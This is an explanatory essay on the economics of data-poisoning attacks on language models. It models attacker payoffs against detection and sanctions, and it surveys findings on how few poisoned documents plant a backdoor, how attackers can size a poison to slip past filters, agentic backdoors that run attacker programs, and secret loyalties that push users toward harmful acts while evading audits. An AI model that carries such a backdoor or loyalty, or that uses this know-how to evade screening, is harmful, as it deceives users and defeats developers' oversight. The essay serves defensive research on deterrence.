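# How detection risk and attack cost change the behaviour of data poisoning attackers

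## What is data poisoning, and why treat the attacker as weighing costs?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training data so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. A model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by programmers, so anyone who supplies some of those examples gains some influence over it. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from trillions of words and word fragments, many of them collected from the public web. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, points to older tactics that are similar, including partisan editing campaigns on Wikipedia and link farms that push web pages up search rankings.

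Some writers define data poisoning more broadly than others. Hershkovitz includes tampering with finished models and with the reference sources that models consult. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) limit the term to attacks that change the training data and leave the training to the victim. They use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and supplies the trained model. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of cost and risk because a data poisoner does not need access to the developer's training systems, but also cannot control what the developer does with the data.

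Some poisoners only want to make a model worse. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from past messages, and found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. Victims tend to notice this kind of sabotage quickly because their product stops working.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, which makes it harder to spot. Fendley and colleagues trace the first demonstration in deep neural networks to a 2017 image recognition experiment, in which researchers digitally added stickers to the stop signs in some training pictures. A model with this kind of backdoor reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads signs with the sticker.

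A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. For example, the head of an AI company might arrange for its model to favour him, and the model might then tilt policy advice and public debate his way across many conversations, without any trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a similar case in *AI Integrity*. They reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that scheme on the principal's behalf in situations nobody foresaw. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency to do this, but thought that could change in the near future. They add that the poisoning itself might look the same as the poisoning behind a simple backdoor, since the two differ mostly in how capable the model is.

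### Where bad data gets in, and who might see it

Developers build a language model in stages, and an attacker's position changes a good deal from one to the next.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns general patterns of language from an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from public websites, code repositories and open datasets. Anyone who can publish on a site that developers scrape can insert data at this stage without breaking into any system. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it shifts the model in the intended direction. The site's moderators might notice the text, as might the developer's data team later, using automated filters and records of where each document came from. But nobody reads trillions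 of words, and Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle with samples designed to look valid.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer turns the raw model into a usable assistant with much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. Most of this data is private, so an attacker generally has to be an insider to poison it, either an employee or perhaps someone at a firm that supplies or labels the data. Insiders can study the filters and write examples that pass them. But they work among colleagues, and a well-run company logs their access and requires a second person to approve changes to a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web data because they expect poison to come from outsiders. Outsiders can also poison post-training where a developer trains on user feedback, by using ordinary accounts to coax out bad answers and give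 them a thumbs-up.

An outside attacker is anonymous but can see only part of what he is doing, while an insider can see what he is doing but is one of the few people who could have carried out the attack. Much of the economics of poisoning depends on this difference.

The next stage is the trained model, a file of numbers called weights. Someone with access to the developer's storage could swap the file for a doctored one, and an outsider could upload a tampered model to a public hub for others to download. Neither attack is data poisoning in the narrow sense, but an attacker choosing among methods will consider both. Evaluators might notice the tampering by questioning the model or examining its weights. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, exposes a swap but not earlier data poisoning, because the poisoned model is then the developer's original file. Banerjee and Aarne doubt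 that questioning alone will find many backdoors. The tester would have to hit on the trigger by chance.

Finally, the operator deploys the model. Many systems look up documents before they answer, so an outsider who plants text in those documents can change the answers without changing the model. The operator's monitoring staff and customers are now watching too. They see the model in real use, so they are best placed to notice a triggered backdoor, but by then it may have done its damage.

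### Finding the data, the model or the culprit

"Detection" can mean discovering the poisoned data, the model's misbehaviour or the attacker's identity. A data team may find planted documents and delete them before training, in which case the attack fails, but the team may never learn who was behind it. An evaluator may establish that a finished model misbehaves without knowing which documents caused it. Fendley and colleagues therefore measure how well the poisoned data avoids notice separately from how well the poisoned model does, and an attack can score high on one and low on the other.

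Attribution means establishing who carried out the attack, which is a further step after discovery and often a harder one. (It is unrelated to what engineers call "data attribution", the tracing of a model's behaviour to particular training examples.) Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution as immature and costly, but without it the attacker usually goes unpunished. Banerjee and Aarne list the consequences for a known culprit, which include criminal prosecution for an insider and diplomatic damage and perhaps retaliation for a state. These come on top of losing the benefit of the attack, which happens whenever it is discovered in time. A stranger whose planted web pages are removed by a filter has lost some effort and can try again next month. An employee whose name is on the altered dataset may face prosecution even if the discovery comes too late to save the model.

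### Where the economic view comes from

Treating an attacker as someone who weighs these risks applies an old idea about crime. Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham wrote about it in roughly economic terms in the eighteenth century, but the modern version dates from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968). The economist Gary Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome, and Becker counted psychic as well as monetary income. The expected utility of an offence is the average of the utility of keeping the proceeds unpunished and the utility of keeping them less the punishment, weighted by the probability of each. Raising either the probability of conviction or the severity of the punishment lowers this average.

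In Becker's account, offenders can have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs. The account requires only that people respond in the expected direction when the odds or penalties change, and Becker said explicitly that he was not assuming perfect knowledge or instant calculation. A poisoning attacker would weigh the value and likelihood of success against the risk of being caught, the sanction that follows and the cost of the attempt.

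Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used economics to study defenders. He later recalled in *Security Economics* that his December 2001 talk, *Why Information Security is Hard*, is often considered the start of that field. In the talk, he argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to weak technology. His best example was the cash machine. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system doesn't bear the losses when it fails. Data poisoning fits this description well, because the volunteers who maintain a public dataset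 could catch bad entries early, but the losses would fall on companies and users they have never met.

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, asked how secure a system must be before a thief no longer profits from robbing it. They called this economic threat modelling. Their thief knows an unreported flaw in widely installed software and uses it on one victim after another. Each use carries one probability that the defenders discover and patch the flaw, and another that the thief is caught and convicted. They assumed that a conviction reveals the thief's methods, so the second probability cannot exceed the first.

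Defenders can hurt a poisoning attacker they never identify by making his technique more likely to be discovered. Suppose each theft has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the flaw a thief relies on. He can expect ten thefts before the flaw is closed. If the chance is one in five, he can expect only five, so the flaw is worth half as much to him even though his risk of prison on each job hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who plans to use a poisoning technique repeatedly, or against several developers who warn one another. It applies much less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

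### What an attacker could do, and what would be worth doing

Researchers in machine-learning security have mostly asked a different question: what is the most damage an attacker with given powers could do? In a 1993 result that Barreno recounts, Kearns and Li counted a learning algorithm as successful if it could, with high probability, find a rule whose error rate is at most ε. They proved that an attacker can in general prevent success if he controls at least a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples. For a tolerated error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the data. The theorem holds regardless of the attacker's motives, wealth, expenses or caution.

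In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley accepts that protecting against every possible attack makes sense in high-assurance settings, but argues that it is entirely the wrong model for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users. These criminals have finite gains and real costs, and must make a profit on average, so many attacks that would work are not worth mounting. Florêncio and Herley gave an example in an earlier paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would return.

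There is evidence that attackers economise. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that, because developing an attack tool has a large fixed cost, mass attackers would tend to exploit one flaw per version of a program, prefer easy flaws, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on about two million attack signatures from observed mass attacks matched these predictions. However, these were attacks on software, and a poisoner's costs may be structured differently.

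The worst-case approach still has a good deal to be said for it. It needs no guesses about what attackers want, and defenders guess badly. It finds weaknesses before anyone uses them, and its findings stay true when an attack that was expensive last year becomes cheap. Where one success would be a catastrophe, as with a backdoor in a military drone, few people would accept "probably not worth their while" as a safeguard. Anderson gave a further reason not to count on attackers running short of money. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to surface. An attacker who tests for a thousand hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who puts in ten million hours will find thousands, and will still probably have missed that one. (Anderson put the chance of having found it at 10%; his own figures give 1%, which makes his point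 stronger.)

A defender with a limited budget cannot use worst-case analysis to decide when to stop adding defences or which of two possible attacks to expect. Those decisions require an estimate of the attacker's gains and costs, which may be poor. Banerjee and Aarne reason this way when they leave profit-seeking criminals off their list of leading threats, because ransomware and data theft pay better than poisoning and are technically easier. The attackers who remain on the list mostly want things that are hard to price, such as military advantage or the satisfaction of a grudge. Becker's concept of psychic income covers such motives in principle, but it gives a defender no way to measure them. Schechter and Smith assumed rational profit-seeking only for thieves, remarking that terrorists probably feel they have less to lose.

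The two approaches overlap. Barreno treated the contest as a game and gave attacker and defender a cost for every outcome. But he mostly assumed a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This simplifies the mathematics but, as he acknowledged, is rarely exactly true. It also leaves out most of what a study of deterrence has to examine. A prison sentence, or a year wasted on planting documents that a filter throws away, harms the attacker a great deal without benefiting the defender by the same amount. Barreno's 1% figure measures what an attacker can do to a spam filter once the messages are in the training set. It doesn't cover the cost of getting them there or what happens to the attacker afterwards, which have to be studied separately.

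## How does the attacker's expected payoff depend on success, detection and cost?

Consider a single attacker who is deciding whether to poison a single model, against defences that stay as they are. (A defender who adapts makes the problem harder.) He spends money on preparing and planting the data. If the developer discovers the attack in time, he gets nothing and may face punishment as well. If nobody discovers it, the attack can still fail, because the planted data may not change the model in the way he hoped. His average gain from one attempt, or expected payoff, is

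s(1−d)B − dF − c

The benefit B is what success is worth to the attacker, in money or its equivalent. The success probability s is the chance that the attack works if nobody detects it, and the detection probability d is the chance that someone discovers it in time to stop it. He therefore gets the benefit with probability s(1−d). The sanction F is what he loses if defenders catch him, through prosecution, retaliation, dismissal or a closed account. The execution cost c is what he spends on the attempt, whether or not it succeeds or is detected.

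F is the attacker's average loss across everything that can follow detection, so it depends on how often investigators identify the attacker. If they identify only one detected attacker in ten, and that one loses $500,000 while the others lose nothing, then F is $50,000.

The attacker breaks even when his expected payoff is zero. Setting the expression to zero and collecting the terms in d gives d(sB + F) = sB − c, so the break-even detection probability is

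d* = (sB − c)/(sB + F)

The attacker profits on average if the true detection probability is below d*, and loses money if it is above. The numerator is the attacker's expected payoff if there were no chance of detection. The denominator is what he loses if detected, which is the benefit he could otherwise have expected plus the sanction.

Suppose that B is $1,000,000, s is 0.5 and c is $1,000. (These figures, like those in all later examples, are invented.) With no sanction, d* is 499,000/500,000, or 0.998, so the developer would have to catch 998 of every 1,000 attacks to deter the attacker. With a sanction of $500,000, d* falls to 499,000/1,000,000, or 0.499, so catching half of them is enough.

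| Detection probability | Payoff with no sanction | Payoff with a $500,000 sanction | Sanction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $449,000 | $399,000 | $4,490,000 |
| 30% | $349,000 | $199,000 | $1,163,000 |
| 50% | $249,000 | −$1,000 | $498,000 |
| 70% | $149,000 | −$201,000 | $213,000 |
| 90% | $49,000 | −$401,000 | $54,000 |

Detection without sanctions does little to deter attackers when attempts are cheap. If a developer catches 90% of attacks, only one attempt in twenty succeeds, but the attacker still makes an average profit of $49,000 on an outlay of $1,000. Sanctions, in turn, do little when detection is rare. If the developer catches only 10% of attacks, removing the attacker's average profit would take a sanction of about $4.5 million, which is more than most people have to lose.

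Raising the execution cost does little to deter an attacker who stands to gain a lot. With no sanction, a tenfold increase in c to $10,000 lowers the break-even detection probability d* only from 0.998 to 0.98. The cost would have to reach about $250,000 to match the effect of the $500,000 sanction. But if success is worth only $5,000, a cost of $1,000 already lowers d* to 0.6. Extra expense therefore deters vandals and petty fraudsters at much lower levels than it deters attackers with more to gain, though the size of the effect depends on measured attack costs.

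### If the attacker keeps the benefit

These results depend heavily on the assumption that detection wipes out the attacker's benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) assumes instead that the attacker receives his reward whether or not the defender detects him, and that detection adds a fixed penalty. This attacker, who might be a spammer or the owner of fraudulent social media accounts, tries to pass as an ordinary user. The paper gives the example of malicious apps, which earn money for their owners before the app store removes them.

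On this assumption, the payoff in the worked example becomes sB − dF − c, and the break-even detection probability with a $500,000 sanction rises from 0.499 to 0.998. Late detection with this sanction deters the attacker exactly as much as timely detection with no sanction, because the sanction happens to equal the expected benefit that timely detection would take away. The same sanction deters more if the developer finds the poison before training than if they find it after the attacker has already benefited.

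Dritsoula and colleagues also suggest that, when no court is involved, the penalty for detection can be the value of the future attacks that an exposed attacker can no longer carry out. A poisoner who loses a set of well-established accounts incurs this kind of penalty.

Other researchers leave out the penalty for detection. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that train a model together to recognise false safety messages. In federated learning, each vehicle trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. An attacker who controls some of the vehicles alters harmless messages to resemble malicious ones but leaves them labelled as harmless, so that the model learns to let malicious messages through. His payoff is his probability of success minus his cost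 as a share of the benefit, so a fixed defence can deter him only by holding his success rate below that cost. In the worked example the cost is a thousandth of the benefit, so the defence would have to hold his success rate below one in a thousand, which repeats the earlier 0.998 result.

Yang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory*, went to the other extreme in a model of network intrusion. They divided the attacker's costs into the resources he uses and the risk of exposing himself, judged that exposure mattered most, and treated it as the whole cost. A general formula needs both terms, because data poisoners range from strangers planting web pages, who are closer to the attacker in the vehicle study, to employees altering their company's dataset, who are closer to the attacker in Yang and colleagues' model.

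The closest published match to the attacker's expected payoff comes from the economics of law. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, describe an offender who succeeds with probability s and is caught with probability d. If caught, he may have to give up part of his gains B, and he may face less than the full sanction F if his attempt failed. If he has to give up all his gains and failed attempts carry the full sanction, their expression reduces to s(1−d)B − dF, which leaves out only the execution cost.

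Some models cover attackers who have already decided to attack. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the attacker chooses an effect and then looks for the lowest-cost way to achieve it by reversing human judgements in a language model's training data. Such research helps estimate c, but it can't show whether a higher c would have deterred the attacker.

### Trying again

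An attacker who faces no penalty if caught can repeat a cheap attack until it works. Each attempt succeeds undetected with probability s(1−d), so he needs 1/[s(1−d)] attempts on average and expects to spend c/[s(1−d)] to succeed once. In the worked example, this expected cost is $2,500 when the detection probability is 0.2 and $20,000 when it is 0.9. The second figure is eight times the first, but it is still only 2% of what success is worth to him.

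A sanction on each detected attempt changes this. If the sanction is $500,000 and the detection probability is 0.9, the developer will catch the attacker an average of 18 times before he succeeds, which brings his total sanctions to $9 million. At a detection probability of 0.2, he is caught an average of half a time per success, which comes to $250,000, and the attack remains profitable. Retries do not change the break-even point, since a series of attempts that each lose money on average also loses money on average. But when the attack is profitable, retries increase the risk to the developer. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

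In practice, training schedules and limited feedback restrict retries. An attacker who poisons web pages has to wait for the developer to collect new data and train another model, and may get only a few chances a year. He may also not know whether the attack failed, and if the released model ignores his trigger, he has little evidence of which stage went wrong.

Failed attempts can also teach the defender. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who try to fool a finished model with altered inputs rather than poison its training data, but these attackers must also weigh expected gains against costs. The researchers gave each failed attack a penalty, which they expected to be close to zero in many cases but larger where failure helps the defender recognise the attacker's methods. If a poisoner's failures help the defender in this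 way, the probability of detection rises with every attempt and the figure of $20,000 is too low.

Samsinger and colleagues also separate the attacker's initial costs, such as gathering intelligence and hiring skilled people, from the cost of each attack. Suppose our poisoner spends $50,000 developing a method and $1,000 each time he uses it. At a detection probability of 0.9, he expects to spend $70,000 in all if he can keep using the method after it is detected. If he has to develop a new method after each detection, he expects to spend $970,000, which is nearly the entire benefit. Like Schechter and Smith's thief, he bears this loss even if nobody identifies him.

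### How much data to plant

So far the attacker has had only one attack available. In reality he also decides how much data to plant, and more data makes the attack more likely both to work and to be noticed. Suppose that x poisoned documents succeed with probability 1−e^(−x/100), so 100 documents give a 63% chance of success and 200 give 86%. Suppose also that all x documents go unnoticed with probability e^(−hx), where h is roughly the chance that somebody notices any one document.

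Ignoring cost and sanction, the attacker wants to maximise the product of these two probabilities. Each extra document adds a little to the first and takes a little from the second. The best size is the point at which the two effects cancel, where e^(x/100) = 1 + 1/(100h). Taking logarithms gives

x = 100·ln(1 + 1/(100h))

If h is 0.001, the attacker does best with about 240 documents and has a 72% chance of undetected success. If the developer raises h to 0.01 by improving its screening, the best number of documents falls to 69 and the chance of undetected success falls to 25%.

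An attacker who kept planting 240 documents after the improvement would succeed only about 8% of the time. A developer who tests a new filter only against the old attack will therefore considerably overestimate the filter, because the real attacker will plant fewer documents and recover some of the loss. The developer's detection figures are also hard to interpret, because the share of attacks caught rises only from 21% to 50% even though the filter has become ten times as sensitive to each document.

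Adding a sanction further reduces the number of documents the attacker plants, and a large enough sanction stops him from attacking. With a benefit of $1,000,000, a sanction of $500,000 and h at 0.01, his best choice is to plant 29 documents, which gives him a 19% chance of undetected success. When the sanction reaches $1,000,000, his best choice is to plant none.

The result assumes that each document carries an independent risk of detection. If a filter that misses one copy of a document will also miss all the others, planting fewer copies gains the attacker little. Other filters check for repetition. The defence that Sagduyu and colleagues propose scores each suspicious sample partly by the number of near-identical samples, so each added copy makes the others easier to detect. In that case h rises with x, and the attacker has a stronger reason to keep the attack small or to vary what he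 plants. How much risk of detection he will accept also depends on his temperament, and *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) includes an adjustable weight for this.

### Staying away, going quiet or going elsewhere

An attacker who faces a higher risk can decide not to attack, which is deterrence. He can also attack on a smaller scale or less noticeably. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) describes fraudsters who find that one huge transaction is likely to attract attention and start making smaller ones more often. The attacker can also switch to another target or method, which is displacement.

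Displacement can start well before the break-even point. Suppose one developer detects 30% of attacks, another detects 10%, and both can impose the $500,000 sanction. Attacking the first is worth $199,000 on average and attacking the second is worth $399,000. A poisoner with time for only one attack will choose the second, even though attacking the first would still be profitable. Becker's theory of crime allows for this, since the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the probability and severity of punishment for competing offences.

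A positive expected payoff is therefore often not enough to make an attack worthwhile. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, assume that an attacker goes ahead only if his gain exceeds his costs by some margin. The margin can represent the value of the next best use of his time. If that alternative is worth $100,000, the break-even detection probability in the worked example with the sanction falls from 0.499 to 0.399.

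An attacker's best alternative to poisoning may be honest work. Becker expected better legal incomes to reduce crime for this reason, and *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea. It combines incentives for participants with a lightweight check on their contributions, so that honest participation is worthwhile and poisoning is not. The proposal covers attacks that damage a model's accuracy and leaves backdoors to future research.

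The three responses can look the same to the developer because all of them can reduce the number of attacks it detects. A new technique that its filters miss can have the same effect. If attackers have merely moved to a competitor, the developer benefits but the public may be no safer. Distinguishing deterrence from displacement therefore requires looking at other targets too.

### Catching more attackers or punishing them harder

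The payoff formula describes a risk-neutral attacker, who cares only about the average result. Other people also care about the spread of results. A 10% chance of a $1,000,000 fine and a 50% chance of a $200,000 fine both carry an average loss of $100,000. A risk-averse person fears the first more because its worst outcome is so bad, while someone who enjoys risk prefers it because he will probably escape the fine.

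Becker concluded from this that raising the probability of punishment by some percentage deters a risk-lover more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. The increase in punishment deters a risk-averse person more, and both increases deter a risk-neutral person equally. Judges had long said that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker reasoned that if they were right, offenders must like risk.

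Klick and Mungan showed that this doesn't follow if offenders also lose their gains. In Becker's version, the offender keeps the proceeds even when he goes to prison. If detection takes them away, a higher probability of detection raises both his expected sanction and his expected loss of proceeds, while a harsher sanction raises only the first. For the poisoner with a $500,000 sanction and a detection probability of 0.4, raising the probability by 1%, to 0.404, costs him $4,000 on average, while raising the sanction by 1% costs him $2,000. He therefore responds twice as strongly to certainty, even though he is risk-neutral. Klick and Mungan proved that some mildly risk-averse offenders will also respond more to certainty, so better detection can be the stronger deterrent even for a poisoner who isn't risk-seeking.

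The argument works only if catching the attacker also stops him or deprives him of his gains. Klick and Mungan contrast police on the beat, who interrupt crimes, with investigators, who mostly find culprits afterwards. For poisoning, the comparison would be between screening data before training and tracing an attack after release. Tracing may still deprive the attacker of some gains if they build up slowly, as they would with a secret loyalty meant to last for years. But if he needed a backdoor to work only once, tracing takes nothing back, and only the sanction can deter him. Klick and Mungan therefore suggest keeping the largest sanctions for completed crimes whose gains are hard to recover.

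The evidence on ordinary crime mostly suggests that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Klick and Mungan cite Lee and McCrary, who found that crime responded more to the likelihood of arrest than to the expected length of the sentence, sometimes by a factor of ten. But they also cite an experiment by Friesen that found the opposite. Klick and Mungan warn that studies of severity may miss real effects, because large changes in punishment are rarer than changes in police staffing. None of these studies measured how data poisoning attackers behave.

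Impatience can have an effect similar to a taste for risk. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that people who value money less if they will receive it later can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, even if they are risk-averse. Raising a sentence from ten years to fifteen will do little to deter someone who thinks mainly about this year.

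### What the attacker believes

An attacker acts on the values he believes to be true. Suppose the sanction is $500,000 and the real detection probability is 60%, but the attacker believes it is 10%. He expects to make $399,000 and goes ahead, although the attempt's actual expected payoff is −$101,000. The developer will probably stop him, but has not deterred him. If the real probability is 10% and he believes it is 60%, he passes up an attack with an expected payoff of $399,000.

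A secret filter can therefore block attacks without discouraging anyone from attempting them. To deter potential attackers, developers have to let them know that data is screened and offenders are pursued, preferably without revealing how to evade the screening. Sanctions likewise deter only people who know about them and expect someone to impose them.

In the security model in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), the attacker's payoff is his rewards minus the costs of his actions and a penalty for detection. The payoff depends on the true state of the network, but he has to choose his actions based on his beliefs about that state.

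The defender's problem is harder because she must guess what the attacker believes. Naveiro and colleagues consider it unrealistic in security to assume, as game theory usually does, that each side knows the other's aims and probabilities. Their defender instead describes her uncertainty about the attacker's gains, costs, taste for risk and beliefs about detection as ranges of possible values. To forecast what the real attacker will do, she draws many imaginary attackers from these ranges, works out the best attack for each one, and counts how often each attack comes up. The method still needs a starting guess about the attacker's beliefs, which may depend on what he thinks she believes about him. The researchers advise stopping this regress at the level where the defender has no more information. They also assumed, rather than observed, that attackers like risk.

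A developer who can't produce such a forecast can still work with limits. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on an attacker's costs, because a system that is safe from an attacker with low costs is also safe from one with higher costs. For poisoning, the developer would combine the lowest plausible cost and sanction with the highest plausible benefit and success probability to find the detection probability that would make the attack unprofitable. The lowest plausible sanction for an anonymous stranger is zero. With the other figures in the worked example unchanged, the required detection probability is again 0.998, so the developer would be unwise to count on deterrence.

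## What does it cost to poison a model today?

The worked examples so far used an execution cost of $1,000 and a success probability of 0.5, both invented. To replace them with evidence, we need to know how many poisoned documents an attack needs and what it costs to get that many into the training data. Researchers have measured the number of documents fairly well for simple backdoors. The published prices are patchier and leave out most of what an attacker would have to pay for.

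### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best-known measurement comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger.

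The test compared the models' output on 300 passages with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant the text was visibly broken. Using 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens that the smallest model normally trains on and 0.00016% of those for the largest.

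Larger models usually get more training data, so an effect of model size could have hidden an effect of diluting the poison. Souly and colleagues therefore trained their two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poison's share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

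The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training on smaller datasets that makes up much of post-training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

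A price estimate based on 250 documents has two limits. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model, and it is useful mostly to a saboteur. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training also did not survive their post-training of the models, so the researchers did not claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished assistant.

### Why a fixed number helps the attacker

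Suppose that n poisoned documents must reach the training set, that each planted document has a probability q of getting there, and that planting one costs k. The attacker has to plant about n/q documents, so his execution cost is

c = K + kn/q

where K is everything he pays regardless of how many documents he plants, such as the cost of developing and testing the attack.

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. At the average document length that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for their smallest model and about 155,000 for their largest. On that assumption, n grows with the dataset, and the amount of clean text protects large models. If n instead stays at 250, the developer can no longer protect the model by adding clean data, and the attacker's cost stops growing with the dataset. The benefit to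 the attacker probably still rises, because larger models tend to have more users and do more important work.

A growing dataset may even make the attack cheaper. If a developer collects twice as much of the same web, the chance q that each planted page is collected roughly doubles, so the attacker needs about half as many pages. But q falls if the web grows faster than the dataset or the developer becomes more selective.

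If each document independently has probability q of entering the training set, an attacker who plants 250/q documents has only about an even chance of getting at least 250 in. Planting 11% more raises that chance to 95%. But if the attacker writes them all in one style, a filter may pass or reject them all, and planting more will not help.

### More complex behaviour and larger models

Some narrow attacks need even fewer samples. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), 100 crafted samples made GPT-2 Small, a very small model, output one person's social security number from elsewhere in its training data, at a rate of up to 100%. Training passed over the data 20 times, which gives each sample more influence than a single pass would.

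More complex behaviour seems to need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that can run commands on a user's computer. Their backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then put the models through full, clean post-training. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, a model of 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on 10.5%.

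Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, though only with the rare trigger and in single runs. The run with the full 0.1% succeeded on 20% of requests, and the run with 2,500 documents succeeded on 1.4%. Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment. A similar amount of text had reliably taught a raw model to write gibberish, but it had only a slight effect when the behaviour was harder and had to survive post-training.

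A 1.4% success rate may still be enough for an attacker who wants to get into any of a million users' computers, but not for one who needs the backdoor to work on a particular machine on a particular day. The success probability s in the payoff formula therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the share of requests on which the backdoor fires.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the agent experiment, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. (All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters.) *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for a poison that promoted one company over a rival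 without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model, at 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest, at 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's general opinions but rarely its response to an unusual trigger. The two groups also used different amounts of data and different kinds of post-training, so the cause remains unclear. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs but say confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. The largest model in any of these pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger.

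### How much data does a secret loyalty need?

Teaching a model secret loyalty seems likely to take many more examples than teaching it a simple backdoor. A simple backdoor only links one phrase to one response, but a secretly loyal model has to infer what would help its principal in each new case.

But a capable model can already describe a prominent politician and his goals, and its training data includes many examples of people with hidden agendas. One sentence in a prompt can get it to play such a role. Poisoning might therefore need little data, because training only has to link a familiar role to a cue. The weakness of this argument is that playing a role on request is easier than keeping to it, without being asked, in situations that the training examples didn't cover.

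In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared the data needed to train a secret loyalty with the data needed for a simple backdoor. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models needed the full dataset of about 60,000 conversations to show this loyalty in around 70% of suitable test conversations. A simple backdoor, which made the 7-billion-parameter model answer a set phrase with a declaration of love for the politician, worked every time after 896 samples. On these figures, the loyalty needed about 67 times as much data.

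That ratio probably overstates the difference. After about 1,000 samples, the simple backdoor also fired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and it took 16,000 samples to cut that to 1%. An attacker who wants a backdoor precise enough to stay hidden would therefore need about a quarter as much data as for the loyalty. Some of the loyalty data also served to make the model more precise, by teaching it when to refuse. Without those conversations, the model acted on its loyalty slightly more often, but it also did so for the wrong politician in 19% of tests. The researchers did not search for the smallest file that would work. They also cite other research in which backdoors emerged from training examples that each looked harmless.

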